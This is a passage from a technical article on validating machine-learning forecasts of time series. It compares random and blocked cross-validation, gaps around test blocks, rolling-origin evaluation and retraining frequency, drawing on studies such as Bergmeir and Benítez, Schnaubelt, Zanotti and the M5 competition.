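Bergmeir and Benítez tested cross-validation on 109 time series in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (2012), which Bergmeir reprinted in the doctoral thesis *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (2013). Forty were synthetic series that depended on their last one to five values, 40 were synthetic series with 10 to 30 relevant lags, and 29 were real series, including laser measurements, tunnel traffic and airport delays. Bergmeir and Benítez kept only real series that passed a stationarity test.

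They withheld the last fifth of each series to represent the unknown future. On the rest, they estimated the one-step error of four kinds of model (a support vector machine, a neural network, lasso regression and ordinary linear regression) in several ways. Random five-fold cross-validation scattered the test rows across time. Blocked cross-validation split the data into five consecutive blocks and tested on each in turn. The last-block test used only the final block for testing, so it is a single chronological split. The table shows how much the RMSE on the withheld data exceeded each estimate, as the median over series and models.

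| Series | Random folds | Blocked folds | Last block only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 1 to 5 lags | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Synthetic, 10 to 30 lags | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Real | 6.1% | 4.6% | 6.0% |

Random folds were hardly more optimistic than a test that respects time order. With some other error measures the estimates were too high instead of too low, and Bergmeir and Benítez concluded that the choice of measure mattered more than the choice of method. Estimates from a single block scattered more widely around the true error. For RMSE, the difference in spread was statistically significant on the real series but not on the short-lag synthetic series. In *On the usefulness of cross-validation for directional forecast evaluation*, Bergmeir, Costantini and Benítez also say that blocked cross-validation gives more precise estimates than a single split because it uses all the data for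 testing.

Although random folds did well, Bergmeir and Benítez recommended blocked cross-validation as the standard procedure because it avoids most of the theoretical problems with little loss. In an older study they review, Snijders compared blocked folds with the last block for simple linear forecasts, found neither clearly better, and suggested the last block because it takes less computation.

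The 2012 experiment included no boosted trees, and both it and the 2018 study compared cross-validation with one chronological split, not with a rolling-origin evaluation that refits the model at many origins. They show that cross-validation can beat a single test at the end of a stationary series, which is a weaker baseline than rolling-origin evaluation.

### Checking a feature table

The assumptions translate into five checks.

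| Check | Where typical tables stand | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon is one step | Often fail: M5 teams forecast 28 days ahead | Leave a gap (below) |
| Every feature is a lag or a repeating calendar pattern | Often fail: year, date, row number, long rolling averages | Drop the column, or test in time order |
| No autocorrelation remains in the errors | Varies; a missing weekly lag is a common cause | Add lags and test again |
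| The series has no trend or other lasting change | Often fail: growing sales or demand | Predict the change instead of the level |
| The table holds one series | Usually fail in retail, where one model covers many shops | Split all series at the same dates |

A weekday column passes the second check although it is not a lag. Its value is known in advance, and no shock to sales can alter it. The date is also known in advance, but it lets a tree group rows by closeness in time, and this does damage even in a stationary series. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a shock of variance 1, so that no forecast can have an error variance below 1. If a leaf holds the days just before and just after the test day, the error of its average is almost exactly

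$$0.55\,\varepsilon_t - 0.50\,\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

which has a variance of 0.55. The next day's value contains nine-tenths of the test day's shock, and the leaf carries it back. A leaf that groups rows by their lag values does much less harm, because those rows all have nearly the same best forecast, whatever the shocks that led up to them.

The third check needs suitable errors. Bergmeir's subsection on cross-validation in *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, states the condition for in-sample errors. These work well for a linear model, but a thousand boosted trees can fit their training rows so closely that they leave little error to test. It is safer to fit the trees on data up to a cut-off date and examine the one-step errors after it in date order.

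The usual test, named after Ljung and Box, adds up the squared autocorrelations $r_k$ of n errors at the first m shifts:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

Suppose 500 errors have an autocorrelation of 0.15 at a shift of one day and none at other shifts. With m = 1, Q is 11.3, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. With m = 24, the default in the R function, sampling noise at the other 23 shifts typically adds about 23, bringing Q to about 34. That is below the 5% threshold of 36.4, so the test would miss the problem more often than not. A forecaster should also check the individual autocorrelations, especially at one day and one week.

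If a table fails only the fourth check, predicting the change in the series can fix it, unless the process itself keeps changing. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) reports better estimates on real non-stationary series from tests that keep time order.

### How wide the gap must be

Forecasters most often overlook the check that the horizon is one step. Suppose the bakery forecasts three days ahead from Monday and again from Tuesday. Monday's forecast can miss because of surprises from Tuesday to Thursday, and Tuesday's because of surprises from Wednesday to Friday. Surprises on Wednesday and Thursday affect both errors, so the errors are correlated even if the model is perfect. In the series with the factor of 0.9, the errors of the best three-day forecasts have a correlation of 0.66 at origins one day apart, 0.33 at origins two days apart, and zero from three days on.

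In general, a forecast from origin t depends on surprises on days t + 1 to t + h. Two origins share at least one such day if they are fewer than h days apart. A training row therefore has to lie at least h days from every test row, which means removing

$$h-1 \text{ rows on each side of a test block.}$$

The same number follows from the data available to a forecaster. The target of the row with origin s becomes known on day s + h, so at origin t only rows with s ≤ t − h are complete. For a one-day horizon the formula gives zero, which agrees with the 2018 result.

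A more cautious rule also removes every training row that has any value in common with a test row. With p lag features, an input of one row can be the target of another if their origins are up to h + p − 1 days apart, so the gap grows to

$$h+p-1 \text{ rows on each side.}$$

For one-step forecasts from four lags, this is a radius of four rows, which Bergmeir and Benítez used. If the table contains rolling averages, p is the number of days the longest one covers.

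This example applies both rules to a table with p = 2 lag features and a three-day horizon, built from 16 days of data. The test block is the rows for days 7 and 8, whose targets are on days 10 and 11. Surprises on days 8 to 11 can affect these rows.

| Origin | Input days | Target day | Days of surprise | Gap of 2 (h − 1) | Gap of 4 (h + p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 1, 2 | 5 | 3–5 | train | train |
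| Day 3 | 2, 3 | 6 | 4–6 | train | remove |
| Day 4 | 3, 4 | 7 | 5–7 | train | remove |
| Day 5 | 4, 5 | 8 | 6–8 | remove | remove |
| Day 6 | 5, 6 | 9 | 7–9 | remove | remove |
| Day 7 | 6, 7 | 10 | 8–10 | test | test |
| Day 8 | 7, 8 | 11 | 9–11 | test | test |
| Day 9 | 8, 9 | 12 | 10–12 | remove | remove |
| Day 10 | 9, 10 | 13 | 11–13 | remove | remove |
| Day 11 | 10, 11 | 14 | 12–14 | train | remove |
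| Day 12 | 11, 12 | 15 | 13–15 | train | remove |
| Day 13 | 12, 13 | 16 | 14–16 | train | train |

The wide gap is hard to justify before the test block. The targets for days 3 and 4 are inputs to the test rows, but a forecaster on day 7 would have had both rows complete and trained on them. After the test block, the rows for days 11 and 12 contain the test targets as inputs. If the model has all the lags it needs, these rows do no harm, for the reason Bergmeir and colleagues give. If it may be missing some lags, removing the rows is a reasonable precaution.

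### Blocks with gaps

Several named methods combine blocks with gaps. In h-block cross-validation the test set is a single row, and the gap removes a fixed number of rows on both sides of it. (The h in the name stands for the size of the gap, not for the horizon.) Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection*, extended this to hv-block cross-validation, which tests a whole block:

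1. Choose a central row and take the v rows on either side of it, so that the test block has 2v + 1 rows.
2. Remove the rows of the gap on both sides of the block, or as many as exist near the ends of the series.
3. Fit the model to everything else and compute its loss on the block.
4. Move the centre by one row and repeat, then average over all n − 2v blocks.

With 1,000 rows and test blocks of 101 rows, this method requires fitting the boosted trees 900 times, which takes a lot of compute. Blocked cross-validation with a gap is a related method that needs only K fits, because it uses K blocks that do not overlap.

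Racine wanted model selection to be consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing the best model approaches 1 as the series grows. Bergmeir and Benítez report that in Racine's experiments the gap improved model choice on series longer than 500 values, and at 5,000 values it raised the probability of finding the correct model by 10%. They doubt that this matters much to forecasters, who seldom have such long series and want accurate forecasts rather than the true model.

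Racine's argument that the method is consistent also has a flaw. It relies on an earlier proof that requires every pair of rows to appear together in the same number of test blocks. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (Zheng, 2019) shows that overlapping blocks cannot meet this requirement. With ten rows and test blocks of five, the two middle rows share four blocks, while the first and last rows never share one. Zheng checked 64 later papers that cite Racine and found that none had pointed out the error. Whether the method is consistent therefore remains an open question. The case for leaving a gap between training and test rows does not depend on that proof.

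Marcos López de Prado developed purged cross-validation in 2017 for finance, where a target often covers a period, such as whether a share price rises over the next ten days. Purging removes every training row whose target period overlaps that of a test row. With one row per day and a ten-day target, it removes nine rows on each side of the test block, consistent with the h − 1 rule. An embargo then removes more rows, but only after the test block, in case the effects of test events linger in later data. A 5% embargo on 1,000 rows removes the 50 rows that follow each block. The combinatorial version divides the series into stretches and tests every pair of them. With six stretches, this gives 15 splits and tests each stretch five times instead of once.

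### What gaps cost, and what they leave

Training on fewer rows usually biases the error estimate upward, as *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) explains. A gap removes more training rows, but the loss is moderate when the folds are blocks. With five blocks of 200 rows, a 28-day horizon and 28 daily lags, a cautious gap is 55 rows on each side of the test block, so testing on a middle block removes 110 of the 800 training rows, or 14%.

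With random folds, leaving the same gap around test rows can remove most of the training data, because almost every training row has a test row nearby. In five-fold cross-validation, a row outside the test set survives a gap of g rows only if none of its 2g neighbours is in the test set, and the probability of that is about 0.8 to the power 2g. For one-step forecasts from four lags, 17% of the rows survive. For ten lags, about 1% do, or seven of the 640 training rows in an 800-row table. Bergmeir and Benítez had to drop this variant for their series with 10 to 30 lags. Racine's consistency argument is even more demanding, since it requires the test block to become much larger than the training set as the series grows. Such a split may help to choose between linear models, but the error of trees fitted to a small remainder is a poor guide to the error of trees fitted to the whole table.

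However wide the gap between training and test rows, some training rows can still come after the test rows. When the third of five blocks is the test set, the model has already trained on the fourth and fifth. This is harmless on a stationary series, but it makes the error estimate too low on the series that rises by 1 a day. Suppose that series has 100 days, the trees have only the date as a feature, and each of the five blocks covers 20 days. In the three middle blocks, the trees predict the nearest training value from either side, and their mean absolute error is 5.5. The first and last blocks have training data on only one side, and the error is 10.5. The blocked estimate is the average over the five blocks, 7.5, but the error over the next 20 days is 10.5, as before. The first block has the same error as the forecast only because the series rises at a constant rate. Only the last block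 has all its training rows before the test rows, as in a real forecast.

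## How rolling-origin evaluation works

Rolling-origin evaluation places every test block after all of its training data, just as a forecaster in practice predicts the future from past data. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, traces one of the first descriptions of the method to 1972. In the classic review, Tashman (2000) concluded that tests on a single series become more efficient and reliable when they use several origins and refit the model at each one.

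1. Choose the first origin, late enough to leave sufficient training data before it.
2. Build the features and targets from data up to the origin only. This includes any averages that go into a feature.
3. Fit the trees.
4. Forecast the next H dates, which are horizons 1 to H.
5. Record each error together with its origin and its horizon.
6. Move the origin forward by a fixed step.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until fewer than H dates remain after the origin.
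8. For each horizon, average the losses over all origins.

With K origins $o_1, \dots, o_K$, the pooled error at horizon h is

$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\,y_{o_k+h}-\hat y_{o_k+h\,|\,o_k}\big|,$$

where the forecast $\hat y_{o_k+h\,|\,o_k}$ uses nothing later than $o_k$.

The bakery's 14 days of sales are enough to illustrate the procedure if we use a persistence forecast instead of the trees and skip step 3. The table shows the absolute errors, in loaves, from four origins.

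| Origin | Sales at origin | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Day 9 | 23 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4.00 |
| Day 10 | 22 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 9.00 |
| Day 11 | 26 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5.33 |
| Mean | | 3.00 | 5.75 | 7.00 | 5.25 |

A single chronological split would give only one row of this table, so the estimate could be 2.67 loaves or 9, depending on the split. Svetunkov (2025) explains in *Rolling Origin*, the manual for an R function that automates the procedure, that the reason for using several origins is that an outlier or a sudden change of level near a single origin can make a poor model look better than a suitable one.

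The order of averaging affects the RMSE but not the MAE. Averaging the four origins' RMSEs gives 6.12 loaves, while averaging all 12 squared errors before taking the root gives 6.60.

Keeping separate results for each horizon is useful because some forecasts get worse with distance faster than others. Among the top 50 entries in M5, Makridakis and colleagues found that errors for single products grew clearly over the 28 days, while errors for larger sales totals stayed roughly level. But with few origins, such a pattern can be accidental. In Svetunkov's example, which has only eight origins, the MAE as a share of mean sales rises from 0.103 one step ahead to 0.125 three steps ahead. The rise is due to chance, because the series consists of independent random numbers and the model forecasts the same value for every horizon.

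### One layout, with dates

A retailer has 1,096 days of sales data, from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025, and forecasts 28 days ahead. Forecasts from thirteen origins, 28 days apart, cover the last 364 days.

| Origin | Date | Training days | Dates scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January 2025 | 732 | 2 January to 29 January |
| 2 | 29 January | 760 | 30 January to 26 February |
| 3 | 26 February | 788 | 27 February to 26 March |
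| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 5 November | 1,040 | 6 November to 3 December |
| 13 | 3 December | 1,068 | 4 December to 31 December |

If one model covers all 28 horizons, this takes 13 fits, plus a fourteenth on all 1,096 days for the real forecast. Each of the 364 days gets one score, and each horizon gets 13. A single chronological split with the same horizon would need one fit and score 28 days, all in December. Whether 364 days are enough depends on how much the errors vary and how long they stay correlated.

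When data are scarce, a forecaster can keep moving the origin past the point where step 7 stops. Svetunkov illustrates this with 25 observations, eight origins and a horizon of three. Starting at observation 15 gives eight forecasts at every horizon. Starting at 17 leaves two more observations for the first fit, but the last two origins have too few observations after them to score all three horizons, so there are eight one-step, seven two-step and six three-step forecasts. The errors from the two setups are not comparable because they come from different origins, so competing models should share the same origins.

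### Expanding or sliding window

The training window in the table expands and always starts on 1 January 2023. A sliding window keeps the same length and drops the oldest days as it moves. A 732-day sliding window would start on 3 December 2023 at the last origin.

*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) uses an expanding window because it is closest to business practice and the only reasonable option for short series. In a test, however, an expanding window trains the models on different amounts of data. The thirteenth model has 46% more than the first, so the pooled error includes models that are probably weaker than the final one. Sliding windows avoid this, and they also drop old data. If the retailer's largest customer leaves on 1 June, an expanding window at the origin of 16 July contains 46 days of the new conditions among 928, or 5%. In a 180-day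 window the share is 26%. But 180 days do not cover a whole year, so the trees cannot learn how December affects sales.

Row weights are a compromise between keeping old rows and dropping them, because they let old rows count for less. Bojer (2022) notes in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* that almost all modern learners accept row weights. Whatever the choice, the test should use the same window as the final model.

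Expanding windows also share most of their training data, so the fold results are not independent, as Chittamuru and colleagues point out. For their icebreaker, they also tried splitting the record into three blocks with no shared data, training on the first 90% of each block and testing on the remaining 10%. This suits a record made up of separate voyages. For the retailer, each model would train on about 329 days, which is less than a full year and less than a third of the final model's training data.

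### The step between origins

A step equal to the horizon scores every day once and keeps the number of fits low, but it can also tie each horizon to one day of the week. Because the 28-day step is a multiple of seven, all 13 origins in the layout are Wednesdays, so horizon 1 is always a Thursday and horizon 3 always a Saturday. If Saturdays are hard to forecast, the three-day forecast looks worse than the four-day forecast because of the weekday rather than the distance.

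The final M5 test had a single origin, on a Sunday, so each horizon fell on only one weekday. Makridakis and colleagues plotted errors against the horizon and found regular waves, with larger errors at weekends. Moving the origin 27 days at a time breaks the link between horizon and weekday, because each horizon then falls one weekday earlier at every new origin. The link does not matter for the average over all 28 days, since each origin covers four complete weeks.

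Shorter steps between origins give more forecasts from the same period. Over 364 days, a step of seven gives 49 origins and 1,372 forecasts, while a step of one gives 337 origins and 9,436 forecasts. Those forecasts still cover the same 364 days, so their 9,436 errors give far less information than 9,436 independent errors would. A daily step does reduce the influence of any particular starting date. It is best to match the origins to the real schedule, using Mondays if the retailer orders every Monday.

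### The gap

Rebuilding the table at each origin, as in step 2, creates the gap of h − 1 rows automatically, because the latest 27 rows have no target yet.

Test targets leak into training when someone builds one table for all three years and splits it by row date. For the first origin, the training set then includes the rows from 5 to 31 December 2024, whose targets fall on test days from 2 to 28 January. Splitting by target date prevents this.

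A further gap, between the origin and the first scored date, makes sense when data arrive late or decisions need lead time. A shop that orders five days before delivery needs forecasts for at least five days ahead. In the example in *Personalized Online Machine Learning* (2021), the first model trains on 15 observations, skips five and predicts the next ten, and the training set then grows by ten for each new fold. The paper also describes a variant for many series, in which the model trains on some series and is tested on later dates of the others. This would suit a chain about to open new shops.

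### Lags shorter than the horizon

A forecast for 10 January made from a 1 January origin cannot use sales from 3 January, so a seven-day lag would be leakage. The historical file includes those sales, so a lag column computed once for the whole file contains them, and the model can use them during the test.

The problem is worst with a lag of one day. The model then makes 28 one-day forecasts, each using the previous day's true value, but they are scored as a 28-day forecast. On a random walk with daily shocks of variance 1, the measured RMSE would be 1, while the best possible forecast from the origin has an RMSE of 3.8 over the 28 days.

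Bojer lists the strategies that contestants have used to avoid this, and the table counts what each one costs in the 13-origin layout.

| Strategy | Models per origin | Fits in total | Newest real sale the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, lags of 28 days or more | 1 | 13 | 28 days before the target |
| One model per week ahead | 4 | 52 | 7, 14, 21 or 28 days before the target |
| Direct, one model per day ahead | 28 | 364 | The day of the origin |
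| One model with the horizon as a feature | 1 | 13, on up to 28 times as many rows | The day of the origin |
| Recursive | 1 | 13 | The day of the origin, then its own forecasts |

The strategy in the first row is the simplest, but it ignores the latest 27 days of sales even when forecasting tomorrow. Direct models use all the available data but require 364 fits, and using separate models for neighbouring days can make forecasts vary from day to day for no reason. The recursive strategy needs only one model and keeps short lags, but it uses its own forecasts as inputs, so its errors carry into later forecasts.

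Suppose nine-tenths of a series' distance from its mean carries over from each day to the next, but a model has learned 0.95 instead of 0.9. If sales today are 10 loaves above the mean, the model's forecast for tomorrow is 0.5 loaves too high. Its forecast for ten days ahead is 6.0 loaves above the mean when it should be 3.5, an error of 2.5 loaves, or five times as large.

Recursive forecasting causes an extra problem for boosted trees, because it can fill the lag column with values that never appear in the training data. A product that sells three units on one day in four averages 0.75 units a day, so a recursive model will put something like 0.75 into the lag column, although the training rows contain only 0 and 3. If a tree splits on whether yesterday's sales exceeded 0.5, it treats every day with that lag as the day after a sale.

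Im, who won the M5 competition, found that his recursive models were more accurate on average than his non-recursive ones but less stable, so he combined the two. A rolling-origin test can reveal such a difference only if it runs the whole recursion from each origin, using predicted values for lags that fall after the origin.

### Refitting, or only updating the inputs

At a new origin, a forecaster can refit the trees or keep the old ones and give them fresh lag values. Refitting takes more computation. Zanotti measured its benefit on two sets of retail data: 28,298 daily product-and-store series from M5, and 15,053 weekly series from VN1, a 2024 competition with sales from 46 retailers. He trained ten kinds of model, each on all the series in a data set together. The tree models used lags, rolling averages and calendar columns as features.

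The M5 test covered 364 days with a 28-day horizon, an expanding window and a new origin every day, giving 337 origins. Zanotti varied only the refitting schedule, from every seven days to a single fit before the test year began. The accuracy figures in the table are RMSSEs, here scaled by the errors of a forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier. Times are total hours for fitting and forecasting.

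| Model | RMSSE, weekly refit | RMSSE, every 30 days | RMSSE, one fit | Hours, weekly refit | Hours, every 30 days | Hours, one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| CatBoost | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

XGBoost and LightGBM were as accurate with trees fitted up to a year earlier as with trees refitted every week. Refitting every 30 days cut the computing time by about 70%. The LightGBM times imply that each fit took about 14 minutes and everything else took nearly an hour, so reducing 49 fits to one makes the job less than 49 times faster.

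Zanotti used the computing times to estimate costs for a retailer of Walmart's size, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, at $3.50 per hour of computing. A year of LightGBM forecasts would cost about $1.53 million with weekly refits, $455,000 with refits every 30 days and $146,000 with a single fit. These estimates assume that computing time grows in proportion to the number of series, from 28,298 to a billion.

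Forecasts of a range of outcomes, which retailers need for safety stock, were more sensitive to skipping refits. The error of the predicted quantiles rose by 3.7% for XGBoost and 2.0% for LightGBM, but fell by 3.5% for CatBoost.

The weekly data are weaker evidence against frequent refits. On VN1, with a 13-week horizon, XGBoost's RMSSE improved from 1.90 with weekly refits to 1.80 with a single fit, but LightGBM scored about 3.5 and CatBoost about 6, against roughly 1.5 for a simple neural network. Refitting hardly matters for models that forecast this badly. Zanotti suggests that the lack of proven settings for this data set may partly explain the poor results. CatBoost was also worse than linear regression on M5 (0.76), so the evidence against frequent refits comes mainly from XGBoost and LightGBM on daily Walmart sales.

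Zanotti attributes this to stable demand in both data sets, without strong trends or drift. The lag features probably helped too, because when a product's sales fall, its lags and rolling averages also fall, and old trees can then forecast lower sales. But old trees cannot adjust to a change in the relation between lags and future sales. Zanotti did not test data with strong drift or retune the settings at each refit.

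A test does not have to refit the model at every origin. The retailer could use 337 daily origins and fit only 13 times, once every 28 days. The errors would then come from trees between 0 and 27 days old, which matches the practice of a company that refits every four weeks. A company that refits every night would be testing a slightly different setup from the one it runs.

After the last origin, the forecaster has to choose a model for the real forecast. Bojer writes that forecasters usually refit on all the data, which is risky because nobody has tested the refitted model. Some contestants in online competitions therefore use the model from the latest fold, or average the forecasts of all the folds' models. These models have been tested, but they were not trained on the newest data.

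### How the M5 leaders validated

Until the end of May 2020, teams in the M5 competition could submit forecasts for a hidden 28-day period up to five times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard therefore tested forecasts from a single origin. The organisers then released the hidden values and based the final ranking on the next 28 days, for which teams got no feedback. The prize-winners relied on their own tests.

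| Place | Model | Validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LightGBM, recursive and non-recursive | Last four 28-day windows |
| 2 | LightGBM, adjusted to a neural forecast of the totals | Last four 28-day windows |
| 3 | Neural networks, recursive | Last fourteen 28-day windows |
| 4 | LightGBM, one model per week ahead | Last five 28-day windows |
| 5 | LightGBM, recursive | Random sample of 500 days |

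Each window is as long as the period to forecast, and the windows sit directly before that period. Four of them cover only 112 days of winter and spring, so the LightGBM leaders preferred recent evidence to a full year. Im compared both the mean and the standard deviation of the errors across his windows, and the standard deviation showed that his recursive models were unstable. The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, avoided the lag problem by training his LightGBM models on calendar and price features, without past sales.

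Alan Lahoud, who finished fifth, validated on random days and used them to decide when to stop adding trees. His final error was almost the same as the third- and fourth-place errors. This fits the earlier evidence that a test can underestimate the error and still be usable for choosing settings, but one good result does not show that random days are a sound way to measure a 28-day error.

Lainder and Wolfinger (2022), who won the parallel M5 contest on uncertainty, warn in *Forecasting with gradient boosted trees* that boosted trees are prone to overfitting and leakage in forecasting. According to Bojer, they used whole years as folds, so no year served for both training and evaluation. This is a form of blocked cross-validation, in which later years help to predict earlier ones.

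Many other teams also failed to select their best forecasts. In the final ranking, 415 teams beat the best benchmark, but 672 had submitted at least one set of forecasts that would have done so. Makridakis and colleagues attribute this gap to misleading validation scores, which probably explain part of it. Luck also contributes, because the 672 figure counts each team's best submission, picked after the event. For teams that made no selection, the system entered whichever submission had scored best on the single leaderboard window.

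### The same name for different tests

Papers use these names inconsistently. In Schnaubelt's terms, "rolling-origin" validation scores each model on all the data after its origin, "growing-window" validation scores it only on the next block, and "rolling-window" validation does the same with a training window of fixed length. Zanotti, Svetunkov and *Personalized Online Machine Learning* all use "rolling origin" for tests that score only a limited period after each origin, as in the steps above. *Forecasting* uses "time-series cross-validation" as another name for rolling-origin evaluation. Zanotti uses "fixed window" for a sliding window, and Svetunkov uses "fixed origin" for a single chronological split.

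If each of the retailer's 13 models had to predict every day up to 31 December, the test would produce 2,548 scores instead of 364. December's block would count 13 times and January's once. The average scored day would be 126.5 days after the end of the training data, compared with 14.5 in the original layout. Schnaubelt considers the extra weight on recent data an advantage, because that data may resemble the future most closely, but considers it a disadvantage that the latest days are also tested with models trained only on very early data. For a 28-day forecast, the disadvantage matters more, because most of the scores would be for days further ahead than the retailer needs to predict.

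## Which method comes closer to the future error when a series changes

Researchers can check an error estimate on old series by treating the last part of each series as the future. The main studies that compare evaluation methods this way date from 2018 to 2020 and use the same design.

1. Set aside the last part of a series, usually 20% or 30%, as a stand-in for the future.
2. Use only the earlier part to estimate a model's error, once with each method: random folds, blocked folds, rolling-origin evaluation and so on.
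3. Fit the same model to the whole earlier part and measure its error on the stand-in future.
4. Subtract this error from each estimate.

If a method estimates an average error of 3 loaves for the bakery and the model then misses by 4 on average, the difference is −1, so the estimate was too optimistic. A method's bias is the average of these differences over many series. Positive and negative differences cancel out in the bias, but not in the mean squared difference. For example, if one estimate is 3 loaves too low and another is 1 loaf too high, the bias is −1 loaf and the mean squared difference is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, which is the squared bias of 1 plus a variance of 4. A forecaster who knew the bias could correct for it, but not for the variance.

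The model in step 3 gets fresh lag values throughout the stand-in future but is never refitted. With 10,000 rows and a fifth set aside, it is on average 1,000 rows old when it makes a forecast. A retailer who refits every four weeks uses much newer models, so these experiments probably overstate how much drift will harm that retailer's forecasts.

### What drift does to a model's score

Schnaubelt derived a formula that explains most of his results. Take a series in which each value, measured from the mean, is φ times the previous one plus a shock of variance σ². The variance of the whole series is then σ²/(1 − φ²). Suppose the true coefficient is $\varphi_{\text{test}}$ when the model makes its forecasts, but the model has learned $\hat\varphi$ from older data. Its expected squared error is

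$$(\varphi_{\text{test}}-\hat\varphi)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi_{\text{test}}^2}+\sigma^2.$$

Dividing by the variance of the series and subtracting the result from 1 gives R². The learned coefficient scatters around the training coefficient $\varphi_{\text{train}}$, with a variance of about $(1-\varphi_{\text{train}}^2)/n$ for n training rows. On average, therefore,

$$R^2 \approx \underbrace{\varphi_{\text{test}}^2}_{\text{achievable score}} - \underbrace{(\varphi_{\text{test}}-\varphi_{\text{train}})^2}_{\text{loss from drift}} - \underbrace{\frac{1-\varphi_{\text{train}}^2}{n}}_{\text{loss from limited data}}.$$

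Schnaubelt's full version adds a correction inside the middle bracket for a process that also changes during the training period.

Now let the coefficient be 0.9 throughout 1,000 training rows and 0.8 afterwards.

| | Test on the past | Future |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable score | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Loss from drift | 0 | 0.01 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| R² | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Almost the whole drop in R² occurs because the best achievable score falls. The outdated coefficient accounts for only 0.01, so refitting would recover very little. If the coefficient rose from 0.8 to 0.9 instead, R² would be 0.64 on the past and 0.80 in the future, so a test on the past would underestimate future R².

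The RMSE changes much less than R² does. With shocks of variance 1, it rises only from 1.00 to 1.014, because the variance of the series falls from 5.3 to 2.8. Schnaubelt scored his regression models by 1 − R², the share of variance they leave unexplained, so his results partly reflect changes in how much the series varies. A forecaster who measures error in loaves would see smaller differences.

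### Simulated series that change slowly

For each kind of change, Schnaubelt generated 1,000 series of 10,000 values, each as long as about 27 years of daily data. Every value depended on the one to five values before it, and the models used the previous five as features. The last fifth of each series stood in for the future. The models were linear regression, a random forest of 100 trees and a small neural network.

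He used ten folds for each cross-validation method and ten origins for each method that keeps time order, with the first origin after 40% of the available data. One version of rolling-origin evaluation scored only the block after each origin, and another scored everything after it. The table shows the root mean squared difference between the estimates for the random forest and the true value, in hundredths of R².

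| What changes | Random folds | Blocked folds | Rolling origin, next block | Rolling origin, all later data | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (stationary) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Coefficients change in random jumps | 13.0 | 12.3 | 10.9 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Coefficients follow a sine curve | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
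| Mean changes in random jumps | 22.5 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| Variance of the shocks decays | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

On stationary series, cross-validation came closest to the future error, in line with the theory for models with enough lags. When the coefficients changed permanently, the methods that keep time order came closer, because their test rows are more recent and so more like the future data. When the coefficients followed a sine curve, cross-validation was again slightly closer. Coefficients that rise and fall return to their old values, so recent data have less of an advantage, and cross-validation gains from training on more rows.

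Much of the difference between the two rolling-origin versions comes from the age of the models they test. Scoring only the next block tests models that are on average 240 rows old, while scoring all later data tests models that are 1,320 rows old. The average age in the stand-in future was 1,000 rows, so scoring all later data was the better match here, though it would not be for a 28-day forecast.

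Random folds miss the future error by a lot when the mean jumps, probably in part because Schnaubelt measured error relative to the variance of the test targets. Suppose a series varies around 0 in its first half and around 4 in its second, with independent shocks of variance 1, and a model always predicts the current mean. Its squared error is 1 everywhere. A random test set mixes both levels, so its targets have a variance of 5 and the model leaves 20% of it unexplained. A test block inside one half has a variance of 1, so the model leaves 100% unexplained. Random folds would therefore look far too optimistic even if they estimated the squared error exactly.

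### Which way the estimates err

Schnaubelt also reported each method's bias for linear regression. The figures below are again in hundredths of R², and are positive where the method overestimated the error and negative where it underestimated it.

| What changes | Random folds | Blocked folds | Rolling origin, next block | Rolling origin, all later data | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
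| Nothing (stationary) | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.38 | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| Coefficients shrink steadily by 10% | −3.19 | −2.95 | −1.78 | −1.47 | −0.82 |
| Coefficients change in random jumps | −1.93 | +0.07 | +0.35 | −0.28 | +0.24 |
| Mean changes in random jumps | −10.22 | −2.77 | −1.10 | −0.04 | −0.74 |

On stationary series, every error estimate was slightly too high because the tested models had fewer training rows than the final one. Shrinking coefficients made every estimate too low, including those from tests that keep time order. For example, if a coefficient falls by 10% over the whole series, it is on average 4% below its starting value in the first four-fifths and 9% below it in the last fifth. In a model with one lag, the achievable R² is the square of the coefficient, so it is about 10% lower in the future than in the average past row. Testing in time order and close to the end of the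 series reduces this bias but cannot remove it, because the decline continues after the last test.

In most of the other cases, variance accounted for nearly all of the mean squared difference. With jumping coefficients, for example, random folds had a bias of about 0.02 in R², but their typical miss was 0.13. The direction of a jump is random, so the misses went both ways and largely cancelled out over 1,000 series. A forecaster with a single series gets one of these misses and cannot tell its direction in advance.

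### How much drift, and how many rows

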